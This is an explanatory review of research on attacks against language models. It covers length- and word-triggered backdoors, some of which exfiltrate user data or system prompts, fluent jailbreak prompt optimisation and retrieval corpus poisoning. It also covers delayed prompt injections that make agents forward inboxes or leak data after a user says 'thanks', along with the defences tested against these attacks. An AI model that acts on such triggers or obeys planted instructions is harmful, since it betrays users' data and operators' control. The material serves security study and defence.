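A filter that removes only a few suspicious words would probably leave this backdoor working, although Cao and colleagues did not test one. But when they divided the passage into six phrases and tried each one alone, none succeeded more than 6.7% of the time. With the sentence triggers that Yang and colleagues tested on BERT, four words out of ten could be enough. One possible reason is that the BERT backdoor only had to change a label, whereas the one Cao and colleagues studied has to overcome the model's safety training.

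Long triggers are less suited to attacks that people must not notice. A harmful request between two pieces of Shakespeare looks odd, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* calls the naturalness of such triggers questionable. Cao and colleagues had already argued that the attacker types the request and only wants an answer, so the trigger doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the text around it. That is reasonable if nobody reads the model's inputs, but a developer who reviews the training data or chat logs might notice the same passage recurring.

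### What "longer" means in later attacks

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on length, partly because most of them compare triggers of only a few words.

In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor using harmless questions and answers, so that a safety filter would not remove the poisoned samples. They tested triggers of two, four and eight tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The success rate rose with trigger length and came close to 100% at eight tokens. The near-100% figure probably reflects a simple rule-based judge, since GPT-4o accepted only 79% to 87% of the same model's answers in the main tests. Kong and colleagues concede that training on harmless data requires slightly longer triggers. They also optimised the triggers to make the model agree to requests, and a longer trigger gives the optimisation more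 words to adjust.

A single word can reliably trigger a backdoor in a tool-using agent. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to look up a user's stored details and send them to the attacker's server. The triggers were one to five ordinary words from a field such as livestreaming or medicine, and they could appear anywhere in the user's question. Across three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, one-word triggers succeeded 94.3% to 96.6% of the time and five-word triggers 97.9% to 98.8%. On general requests, the backdoor activated by mistake about 1% of the time with one-word triggers and 0.1% with five-word triggers.

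In these agents, each added word is another condition for activating the backdoor, not part of a passage that the model must recognize as a whole. The true false trigger rates may also be higher than reported. Zhang and Pei describe clean training samples with none of the trigger words, but don't mention any with only some of them. The TrojanLM experiments showed that a model trained without such partial samples may react to a single trigger word. This would rarely show up with general requests, but it might with a livestreamer's everyday questions.

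A longer trigger did worse when the attacker edited the model's weights directly instead of training it on poisoned text. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated a change to the weights that pushes the model towards compliance when it processes the trigger. On Llama 3, the two-letter trigger "cf" succeeded 53.5% of the time, and a phrase of three unusual words succeeded 28.8% of the time. With the phrase, the model more often started to comply but then gave no useful answer. The common word "here" succeeded 65.9% of the time, but it was useless as a trigger because the edited model also answered 61.3% of harmful requests without it.

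Yin and colleagues do not explain why the phrase did badly, and they tested only one phrase. Their method uses the activations at the last token, and perhaps a phrase produces a less consistent pattern there than a single rare token does. Their long trigger has three words, the same number as the short triggers in the 2023 study, so the result is evidence about this method of editing weights but provides little evidence about passages of 30 words.

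### Words inserted between the parts of a trigger

Filler can also separate the parts of a trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to give the wrong label when a text contained "James Bond". They then put 1 to 20 names or common nouns between the two words, which were never separated this way in training. They also trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, which were either similar or dissimilar to it in the model's internal representation of words. The table shows the attack success rates.

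| Words inserted | "James Bond" only | With similar triggers | With dissimilar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

In the model trained on one trigger, inserting three words between "James" and "Bond" removed most of the benefit of having both. The separated words did little better than "James" alone, which succeeded 42.7% of the time, or "Bond" alone, at 40.8%. An unrelated name also produced the wrong label in about 20% of cases, so the remaining effect is smaller than it looks.

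Training with similar triggers made the backdoor almost unaffected by the inserted words. Training with dissimilar triggers did not, so the improvement did not come just from having more poisoned samples. The model seems to have learned a looser pattern. This was a drawback for the attacker because "James" alone now activated the backdoor 70.9% of the time, which would make accidental activation more common.

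Taken with the agent results, this suggests that a trigger still works with filler inside it mainly when training has prepared the model for it. Zhang and Pei scattered their trigger words through the training questions, and the agents still responded to them in new positions. Sivapiromrat and colleagues always kept the two words together in training, and a small gap between them disrupted the trigger unless training on similar triggers had made the model less dependent on the exact pattern.

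None of these four experiments measured whether longer triggers survive safety retraining better, so they do not contradict the 2023 result, but they do show that it cannot be extended to every kind of attack. Extra text does not always help in other settings either. In Hidden Backdoors, for example, longer generated sentences helped in toxic-comment detection but much less in the other tasks.

### MetaBackdoor: the length of the input as the trigger

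In the attacks described so far, the model reacts to something about the wording. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the number of tokens as the trigger, so any text of the right length activates the backdoor. This is possible because transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, process the tokens of their input in parallel and need separate information about their order. A transformer can use the same information to detect how long the input is.

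If L is the length of the input in tokens, the attacker can choose one of three conditions:

- Threshold: L ≥ τ, where τ is a minimum length
- Band: τ₁ ≤ L ≤ τ₂, a range of lengths
- Exact: L = τ, a single length

The poisoned samples are ordinary texts that meet the condition and have the attacker's label. Wen and colleagues avoided repetitive filler and abrupt cuts, which the model might have learned to recognize instead of the length.

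In the main test, models sorted news articles by topic. Wen and colleagues added 300 poisoned articles to 3,000 clean ones. All three conditions succeeded at least 96% of the time on four models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, and reached 100% on Qwen 3 and Phi-4. A clean model chose the attacker's label for about 25% of the same articles. The attack also worked on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on tests of logical inference and general knowledge. It succeeded 91% of the time on average with only 90 poisoned articles, and close to 100% of the time when poisoned articles made up about 5% of the data.

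Gemma 3's accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than one percentage point for news articles and by 5.6 points for general knowledge questions. But these figures cover only inputs that do not meet the length condition. If the trigger is a minimum length, the backdoor also mislabels every innocent text that is long enough, and the owner of a news classifier would probably notice that all long articles receive the same topic. A trigger that requires an exact length mislabels fewer innocent texts, but the attacker has to know how the application formats its input and measures its length.

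Adding correctly labeled texts as long as the trigger to the training data can also weaken the backdoor. Wen and colleagues added up to 100 such texts.

| Condition | 20 correctly labeled texts | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 96.9% | 96.7% | 78.1% |
| Band | 98.1% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| Threshold | 98.0% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

The threshold version held up best. However, if this test used 300 poisoned articles, as the main test did, the wrong labels would still outnumber the added correct ones by three to one. The experiment does not show whether the attack would work on a real dataset, which might contain thousands of long, correctly labeled texts for every hundred poisoned ones.

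### Evidence that the model measures length

Wen and colleagues tested their explanation more directly than Cao and colleagues did, by changing the position information while keeping the text the same. Their Gemma 3 model had a threshold of 90 tokens, so articles of 30 to 60 tokens should not activate the backdoor. The model chose the attacker's label for 24.2% of these articles, the normal share for that topic.

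Adding 40 or 80 to every position number changed nothing, because the model uses the distances between tokens rather than their absolute positions. Doubling the distances raised the share to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%, although the words in the articles stayed the same. In another test, adding 50 padding tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect. These results are good evidence that the backdoor responds to the apparent distance between the tokens the model attends to, rather than to a feature of long articles such as subject or style.

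The model counts tokens only approximately. In one version, it was trained to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens, but it already did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. It revealed prompts that had not appeared in training, so it had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given. Training on more clean examples near the boundary made the jump in success rate sharper but lowered the highest rate it reached.

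### Activation during an ordinary conversation

When the trigger is a length threshold, an ordinary conversation can set it off by growing long enough. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, the payload was a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The user typed nothing unusual, and the model received the whole conversation so far with each new message. The model produced the command with the correct text in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The last group contained only 32 trials, and the researchers checked only the first 30 tokens of the copied text. The attack also works only if the application carries out such commands without asking the user.

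Attackers can combine a trigger word with a minimum input length. Wen and colleagues trained a model to react only when the input began with "cf" and was long enough. At first the model also reacted to "cf" in short inputs, because a rare word is easier to learn than a length. Adding more clean examples just below the length threshold largely corrected this.

After further training on news classification, the version of the backdoor that reveals the system prompt still worked about 40% of the time. News classification is an unrelated task, so this result does not show how well the backdoor would survive the safety retraining used in the 2023 study.

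### Defenses against a length trigger

ONION has no suspicious word to remove from these inputs. At its strictest setting, it shortened articles from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, and the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The success rate fell slightly because some articles dropped below the length threshold when they lost words. BAIT, a scanner that looks for a suspiciously consistent output, did not find the backdoor either.

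STRIP worked in some cases by accident, because the text it mixes into each input added about 60 tokens. Articles of 65 to 70 tokens ended up well above the 90-token threshold, and the backdoored model's answers became almost identical, which exposed the backdoor. Articles of 25 to 34 tokens ended up close to the threshold, and the model's answers to them varied about as much as a clean model's. If the trigger were an exact length or a narrow band of lengths, the added text could push the input past it.

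A defender who suspects a length trigger can test for one without knowing any trigger words. Wen and colleagues suggest writing inputs with the same meaning at several lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. A length threshold should be easy to find this way if the test inputs are long enough. An exact length would require a finer search, though lengths next to the target can also activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

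## Searching for adversarial text that reads naturally

A backdoor attacker has to alter the model or its hidden prompt, whereas an attacker using an optimised prompt changes only the input text. A program edits the text and keeps the changes that improve a score. GCG, a 2023 attack, used this kind of search to find strings that make safety-trained chatbots answer harmful requests. The strings are gibberish with perplexities above 100,000, so a perplexity filter catches them easily.

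Later attackers added fluency to the score. This lowered the perplexity of the text but did not always make it readable.

### The score that FLRT minimises

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, searched for fluent text to place around a harmful request. They tested it on chatbots that are now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The search minimises a sum with three parts:

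L = L_attack + λ_p × L_perplexity + λ_r × L_repetition

L_attack measures how far the chatbot is from complying. Earlier attacks rewarded any text that made the chatbot start by agreeing, but Llama 2 often agreed in the first line and then refused. Thompson and Sklar instead made a copy of the chatbot without its safety training. Much of L_attack measures how far the original's predictions are from the copy's over a longer stretch of the answer.

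L_perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, so lowering perplexity from 100,000 to 33 reduces this term from 11.5 to 3.5. L_repetition grows each time a token recurs, and each repeat adds more than the last. The λ values are again weights, and a heavier fluency penalty weakens the attack, so the attacker has to balance fluency against attack strength.

### How the search exploited perplexity

With only the perplexity penalty in place, the search found ways to lower the score without writing naturally. One was to repeat the same token dozens of times. After a model has seen a word several times in a row, it expects to see it again, so each repeat is cheap. Suppose a text has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.02 each, which gives a perplexity of 50. Adding 20 repeats with a probability of 0.9 each brings the perplexity down to about 7.5, although the text is now worse. (These numbers are invented.)

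The search also found strings that had low perplexity under Llama 2 but made no sense to a person. One prompt with both faults had a perplexity of 17.6.

The repetition penalty dealt with the first problem. To deal with the second, Thompson and Sklar averaged the perplexity penalty over two or three models, because a nonsense string that exploits a quirk of one model is less likely to also exploit the others. But the repetition penalty also penalizes ordinary words such as "the", and averaging can't remove a weakness that all the models share.

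Some long prompts also mixed languages, a third problem that averaging did not solve. When the search began from random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed in different places and grew. Each patch was fairly fluent, but the whole text was not coherent, and changing one token at a time could not easily turn it into one language. Starting the search from an empty prompt, a single token or a passage written by a person prevented the mixing.

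### Results on Llama 2

Thompson and Sklar ran a separate search for each of 520 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table compares their results on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot with those of six other attacks.

| Attack | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | above 100,000 |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 769.3 |
| BEAST | 12% | low |
| AdvPrompter | 23.4% | 86.8 |
| ASETF | 37% | 32.6 |
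| COLD-Attack | 67.1% | 26.5 |
| FLRT | 96% | 32.9 |

The comparison is rough because earlier papers judged success differently, and some measured the perplexity of the added text alone, while FLRT's figure also covers the request. More importantly, the searches behind the 96% used neither the repetition penalty nor the average over several models, and the resulting prompts often repeated tokens. The result shows that an attack can combine high success with low perplexity, but not that the text read naturally.

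The same method succeeded at least 93% of the time on three other small chatbots. On one of them, Phi-3-mini, the average perplexity was 287, so low perplexity was harder to reach on some models than on others.

Low perplexity has since become easier to achieve. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes added text with a median perplexity of 23, and reports that a published filter set to catch strings like GCG's was not enough to stop it. That filter scores the whole prompt, so ordinary words in the request can offset strange ones in the added text. Scoring only the added text might help, if the defender can tell where it starts. Low perplexity did not help as much against a filter that examined the meaning of the chatbot's answers.

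### One prompt for many requests

In another experiment, Thompson and Sklar used both fixes to write a single prompt for many requests, optimising it on ten requests and three models at once. On new requests it succeeded 88% to 90% of the time against those models, with perplexities of 106 to 124. These are three to four times the perplexity of the Llama 2 prompts in the table, which were each optimised for only one request and one model and could repeat tokens freely.

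The prompt suited the three models used in the search but transferred poorly to most others, possibly because it depended on features they lack. It succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 12% to 15% on three GPT-4 models and 3% on Llama 3.

The prompt had a long, rambling opening before the request and shorter formatting instructions after it. Thompson and Sklar removed some of the text and tested the rest on Llama 2 to see which parts mattered.

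| Text kept around the request | Success |
|---|---|
| Everything | 90% |
| Ending, and roughly the first quarter of the opening | 76% |
| Ending, and the first few words of the opening | 54% |
| Ending only | 43% |
| Opening only | 1% |

The ending was essential, and the opening roughly doubled its effect. About three quarters of the opening contributed only 14 percentage points, while a much shorter stretch near the beginning contributed 22. Thompson and Sklar say they are unsure what to make of the long passage. They did not run a new search for a shorter opening, so the test doesn't show whether one could have worked as well.

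### The length experiment

Thompson and Sklar also tested length directly by starting searches from prompts of different lengths and letting each prompt grow or shrink by no more than 10%. They ran every search until the combined score for attack strength and fluency stopped improving, and averaged five runs per length. Longer prompts reached better scores.

Longer prompts may improve the combined score for two reasons. They give the search more words to adjust, which should strengthen the attack. They also give the model more context for predicting each later word, which can lower perplexity even if the attack is no stronger. Because the experiment reports only the combined score, it doesn't separate these effects or show how much the success rate rose.

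### Documents that must rank highly in a search

Unlike a jailbreak prompt, which only has to affect the chatbot that reads it, a planted document may first have to be selected by a search engine. Many applications search for documents related to a user's question and give the best matches to a language model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A program called an encoder turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, and the application picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's.

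*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) uses a language model to write documents for an attacker who can add a few to the collection, for example by publishing web pages. The attacker wants these documents to appear for any question that mentions a certain company. Each document must match many possible questions, influence the answer and read well enough to pass a filter.

The language model writes the document one token at a time. At each step it proposes several continuations, and the program keeps the versions with the best total score:

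score = readability + similarity to a sample of questions

To measure readability, the program asks a language model whether the text is readable and compares its raw scores for "yes" and "no":

readability = (z_yes − z_no) / (z_yes + z_no)

If the raw scores were 22 for "yes" and 18 for "no", readability would be 0.10. Readability above a certain level doesn't improve the text's overall score, so the search can then focus on increasing similarity.

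The main test used ten company and product names. Each planted document opened with a plain instruction to express love or hatred for the company, followed by only 30 generated tokens. The table shows how often at least one of these documents appeared among the top results for new questions.

| Encoder | First result | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 18.4% | 46% | 60.8% |
| GTE | 6% | 19.5% | 36% |
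| GTE-Qwen | 7% | 23.5% | 41% |

When a document reached the top five, the answer included the attacker's negative phrase 57% to 78% of the time and the positive one 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the answer. On Contriever, the whole attack would therefore work for roughly a quarter to two fifths of questions. Asking GPT-4o for a passage with frequent mentions of the company put a document in the top five only 6% of the time, so most of the effect came from the search for adversarial text.

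Generated text can also promote an existing document. Zhang and colleagues added it to 20 pieces of misinformation and asked new questions on the same topics. The misinformation reached the top five results for 33.5% of questions on Contriever, up from 4.5%, and for 43% on GTE-Qwen, up from 16.5%.

### Readability compared with perplexity

Zhang and colleagues built a filter that uses GPT-4o to rate a text's readability from 0 to 5, and compared it with a perplexity filter. They tested both on their own adversarial texts and on those of BEAST, an attack that builds text from likely tokens but doesn't check it for readability. They set each filter to catch 80% of the adversarial texts and counted how many genuine texts it also flagged.

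| Adversarial text | Genuine texts flagged by perplexity | Genuine texts flagged by readability |
|---|---|---|
| Search documents, BEAST | 13.3% | 0% |
| Search documents, Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts, BEAST | 99% | 5% |
| Jailbreak prompts, Adversarial Decoding | 99% | 25% |

BEAST's texts score as fluent but do not read naturally. The perplexity filter could not separate its jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, but the readability filter did so with few mistakes. Its search documents mostly repeated the company's name in broken sentences.

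Adversarial Decoding evaded the readability filter much better, as expected, because it optimises a similar measure. But its search documents were easier to catch with the perplexity filter, which flagged 16.7% of genuine documents, compared with 63.3% for the readability filter. A false positive rate of 16.7% is still too high for most uses, but the result suggests that defenders should not replace one score with the other.

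Making the documents readable reduced the attack's success only slightly. On Contriever, the readable documents reached the top five 46% of the time, compared with 53% for BEAST's, and on GTE-Qwen the two rates were almost equal.

Three student volunteers also rated texts that the program had written at different readability levels. Their average rating rose from 1.55 out of 5 at the lowest level to 4.22 at the highest, so the automatic score tracks what people find readable. However, the texts were responses to ordinary prompts, not planted search documents. One of the printed attack documents names the company six times in a single generated sentence, which a person could read easily and still take for spam.

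Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, give another example of the gap between the two measures. Their planted documents were meant to be useless to readers, and the examples printed in the paper are nonsense. Yet the planted documents' average perplexity ranged from 159 to 522 across six datasets, compared with 6,000 to 59,000 for an older method that swaps words one at a time. On a dataset of short questions, a perplexity filter would struggle to tell these documents from real ones.

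### Transfer between search encoders

Zhang and colleagues say that documents tuned to one encoder don't work well on others, though they give no figures. If so, an attacker has to know which encoder an application uses, and a defender could check results with a second one. Changing the topic doesn't seem to cause the same difficulty. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) reports that passages optimised on general questions also reached the top results for 94.1% of financial questions when the encoder stayed the same.

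A newer attack transfers much better. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to rewrite the top search result for a known question so that it contained false facts. The training rewarded rewrites that one search model ranked above the original. It also penalised copying the question, which is an easy way to rank higher, much as repeating tokens was an easy way to lower perplexity in FLRT.

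They then tested the rewrites on five other search models, including a commercial one from Cohere. The best generator's document ranked first for 68% to 89% of questions on average, depending on the search model. Perplexity stayed low, averaging between 12 and 32 across the generators. In a test with 100 questions, chatbots answered up to 70% correctly when given genuine documents, but only about 30% when the planted documents were included.

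The two attacks have different tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. Huang and colleagues write one document for one known question, starting from a text that already ranks first. Even a larger language model with no special training took first place 49% to 66% of the time when given this task on the same five search models. Almost any search model will score a fluent rewrite of a good answer as relevant. Adversarial Decoding has to match a whole class of questions with 30 tokens, so it may rely more on the quirks of a particular encoder.

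### Additions of about three tokens

Another attack uses much shorter text, which casts doubt on the link between length and stealth. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with short additions to a harmful request and lengthened them only when the search stalled. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the additions averaged 3.16 tokens, compared with a fixed 20 tokens for four rival attacks.

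They tested three defences. The first, a perplexity filter, scored every stretch of three tokens, so a long ordinary request could not hide a strange addition. The second, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and goes with the majority of the responses. It relies on optimised strings tending to fail when characters change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that altering 10% of the characters can cut their success rate below 1%. The third had another model paraphrase the prompt.

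| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| I-GCG | 15% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

COLD-Attack also optimises for fluency, which helped it get past the perplexity filter but not the other two defences. Xiu and colleagues conclude that the added text has to be both fluent and short, because a short phrase has fewer characters to corrupt and its meaning survives a paraphrase.

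The arithmetic supports only part of this. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a 13-character phrase stays intact in about 25% of copies, and an 80-character string in about 0.02%. But 25% is well short of a majority, so to get past SmoothLLM so reliably, the short phrases must usually work even when misspelled. Their meaning therefore probably matters more than their length.

Rival attacks aim for an answer chosen in advance, while this one repeatedly samples the chatbot's own answers and steers towards the most harmful and relevant. It searches with the defence in place, so it can adapt to it. An attack counts as successful if any answer tested during the search passes the judge, and the search can run for 30 rounds. If a chatbot gave a harmful answer 5% of the time by chance, 30 attempts would produce at least one 79% of the time. Repeating the unaltered request the same number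 of times would show how much the added words contribute.

### Was length ever needed?

A jailbreak can succeed without a long passage, but harder targets did need more text. Xiu and colleagues' additions averaged 7.34 tokens across 40 models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 3.2 tokens for the smallest model to 21.5 for the largest. The program adds words only when it is stuck, so length seems to help mainly by giving the search more options to try. Long backdoor triggers seemed to offer a different benefit, which was surviving later training.

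Longer adversarial passages can also rank better in some search engines. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* tested ColBERT, which represents a document with many lists of numbers instead of one. With 50 planted passages of 250 tokens each, at least one reached the top 20 results for 20.1% of questions, compared with 11.5% when each passage had 50 tokens. With a single passage, the rate was 0.1% at both lengths. The passages were not optimised for readability, so looking natural does not explain the gain.

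A defender may not need long examples to prepare for long attacks. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five chatbots to refuse harmful requests followed by GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked them with strings of up to 120 tokens. Their theory, which they proved for a much simpler model, predicts that the risk depends on

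√(length in the attack) / (length in training)

If attackers make their strings four times as long, the defender has to double the length used in training to keep the ratio the same. Success rates on the real chatbots followed this ratio closely for GCG attacks, but less consistently for other attacks. Training on 20-token strings cut the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every test.

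The same training protected less against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request instead of adding a string to it. On the Vicuna chatbot, training on 20-token strings cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, and training on longer strings didn't lower it further. Learning to refuse long gibberish evidently doesn't teach a chatbot to recognise every harmful request written in ordinary prose.

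## Dormant instructions planted in ordinary documents

An instruction planted in a document can lie dormant while the model carries on with the user's task, and take effect only when some later event occurs. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an explosive prompt. An optimised prompt, by contrast, has to change the model's response as soon as the model reads it.

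Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one email contains a one-sentence instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger once the user says thanks. The summary looks normal, but when the user replies "thanks", the assistant forwards the emails. The user's "thanks" is the trigger, forwarding the inbox is the payload, and the rest of the email is filler. The attacker may also add a reason for the assistant to comply.

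An explosive prompt resembles a backdoor, since the behaviour stays hidden until the trigger appears. But a trained backdoor stores the link between trigger and payload in the model's weights, while an explosive prompt puts it in the text of the conversation. As with other prompt injections, the attacker needs no access to the model and can try the same sentence on any model. However, the whole rule is in plain words where a filter could find it, and it disappears when the conversation ends unless the agent saves it somewhere.

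### Earlier attacks with delays and wrappers

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described delayed instructions in 2024, in *Google Gemini*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. A later post, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, explains that the delay helps because Gemini generally refused to use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted text. Rehberger's document made Gemini include a conditional request in its summary and then ask the user a question. When the user answered, Gemini treated the answer as permission and saved false details about the user to its long-term memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low.

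In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. According to SafeBreach (2026), a security company involved in that work, Google's safeguards stopped a planted instruction from immediately activating an unrelated tool. The researchers got around this by making the instruction wait for a word such as "thanks".

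Other attackers tried to make a planted instruction work immediately. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) used a search based on GCG to write a wrapper for the instruction, typically 15 tokens before it and 5 after. The wrapper is meant to make the model treat the instruction as its task. The wrapper worked 91% of the time on average across four open models, at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten wrappers.

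The wrappers are gibberish with scraps of computer code, but Pasquini and colleagues placed the wrapped instruction in ordinary filler, a passage on a subject that users might ask about, so that a search would select it. In a simulated retrieval system that splits documents into 500-character pieces, the whole instruction reached the model about 80% of the time. An explosive prompt can be placed in the same kind of passage, but it is an ordinary sentence and needs no optimised wrapper.

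### The matched experiment

To test whether the condition matters, Szczepaniak and colleagues built 896 pairs of attacks. The attacks in each pair had the same harmful goal, surrounding document and tools, but one told the agent to act immediately and the other to wait for the trigger. The researchers ran the tests in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use working tools in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office applications.

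Each test had two steps. The user first asked for something harmless, which led the agent to read the planted document, and then sent a message containing the trigger. An attack succeeded if the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted, such as a bank transfer, at either step. Tests of the immediate instruction included the same second message, so both the immediate and conditional versions had two chances to succeed.

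The table shows success rates as percentages. The last three columns split the conditional attacks by trigger: a closing remark such as "thanks" or "bye", a verb for a task the agent might do, or what the paper calls a meta reference.

| Model | Immediate | Conditional | Closing remark | Task verb | Meta reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 59.6 | 19.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
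| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 31.1 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 | 26.7 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

The immediate instruction never worked at the second step. In most models, the conditional instruction almost never fired before that step. The small Llama model was the exception, acting on 10.3% of the conditional instructions as soon as it read them. Only 8.4% of its attacks stayed dormant at first and then fired, so much of its 18.6% is ordinary prompt injection.

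Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest for capable, well-aligned models, because these refuse the immediate instruction and so an attacker gains the most by delaying it. The Qwen models are an exception, since they also refused every immediate instruction but rarely obeyed the conditional ones and often called the planted text a phishing attempt. Refusal of immediate instructions is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will handle conditional ones.

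Success also depended on the goal. Grok carried out some attacks for each of the nine kinds of goal, including 64% of those meant to make unwanted travel bookings. Llama-3.1-70B made none of those bookings, but it let an outsider into a Slack workspace or channel in 75% of the attacks with that goal. The averages would change with a different mix of goals or triggers.

### Why waiting for the user might help

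The paper recommends that attackers use closing remarks as triggers, partly because users pay little attention at the end of a conversation. Inattention could help an attack go unnoticed, but it can't explain why the models obeyed planted instructions more often after closing remarks, since the benchmark scripted the user's messages. One possible reason is that a user who says "thanks" isn't requesting anything, so the model has no other task competing with the planted one.

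The condition both delays the action and ties it to something the user says. Rehberger's explanation for Gemini relies on the second effect, because the model wrongly treats the user's reply as a request. To separate the two effects, the matched experiment would also need delayed instructions that don't mention the user.

Another test fits Rehberger's explanation. SecAlign is a defence that trains a model to ignore commands in retrieved text. In Llama 3.3 70B, it cut the success rate of immediate instructions from 18.7% to zero, but that of conditional instructions fell only from 27.5% to 11.8%. All the remaining successes came at the second step, when the latest message was from the user and contained nothing suspicious. Extra training on 1,200 examples of delayed attacks lowered the rate only to 9.6%.

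Without the defence, this model obeyed immediate instructions 18.7% of the time, far more often than Llama-3.1-70B did in the main experiment. The advantage of a delay can therefore be much smaller than the 0.1% and 26.1% in the table suggest.

### Trials on nine commercial agents

Szczepaniak and colleagues also tried the attack on nine products in August 2026. For the coding agents, they put the instruction in a software project's README file, which normally explains what the project does. The user asked the agent to download and read the project, then sent a harmless message containing the trigger word. The attack counted as a success if data the researchers had planted reached a server they controlled. For Google Assistant, the goals included controlling home devices and deleting calendar events.

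| Agent | Model | Immediate | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3% | 83% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash | 0% | 70% |
| Devin CLI | SWE 1.6 | 0% | 57% |
| Amazon Kiro CLI | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 57% |
| Cursor CLI | Composer 2.5 Fast | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Google Assistant | Not stated | 0% | 50% |
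| OpenAI Codex | 5.4-mini, low reasoning | 0% | 43% |

Each rate comes from only 30 trials, so the 43% for Codex is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 61%. The gap between the two versions is far too large to be chance, but its size depends on the immediate instructions used for comparison. These were plain commands, and according to the paper, stronger ones could narrow the gap. Several of the agents ran small, fast models, so the results don't show how the same products would do with their best models.

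The strongest models resist ordinary prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In browser tests described in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 without added safeguards worked 3.7% of the time. None worked across 129 scenarios when Anthropic added a scanner for incoming text and a check that blocks dangerous actions. The action check could also help against delayed attacks, because it runs when the agent tries to act. But neither set of figures separates immediate instructions from delayed ones, and Grok's results show how much the two can differ.

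### Longer sessions and saved instructions

The matched experiment ended after two steps. In a real session, the agent may summarise or drop old text before the user says the trigger, which could stop the instruction from working. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed attacks on seven models, including some newer ones, and compared attacks within a session with attacks on what an agent saves for later.

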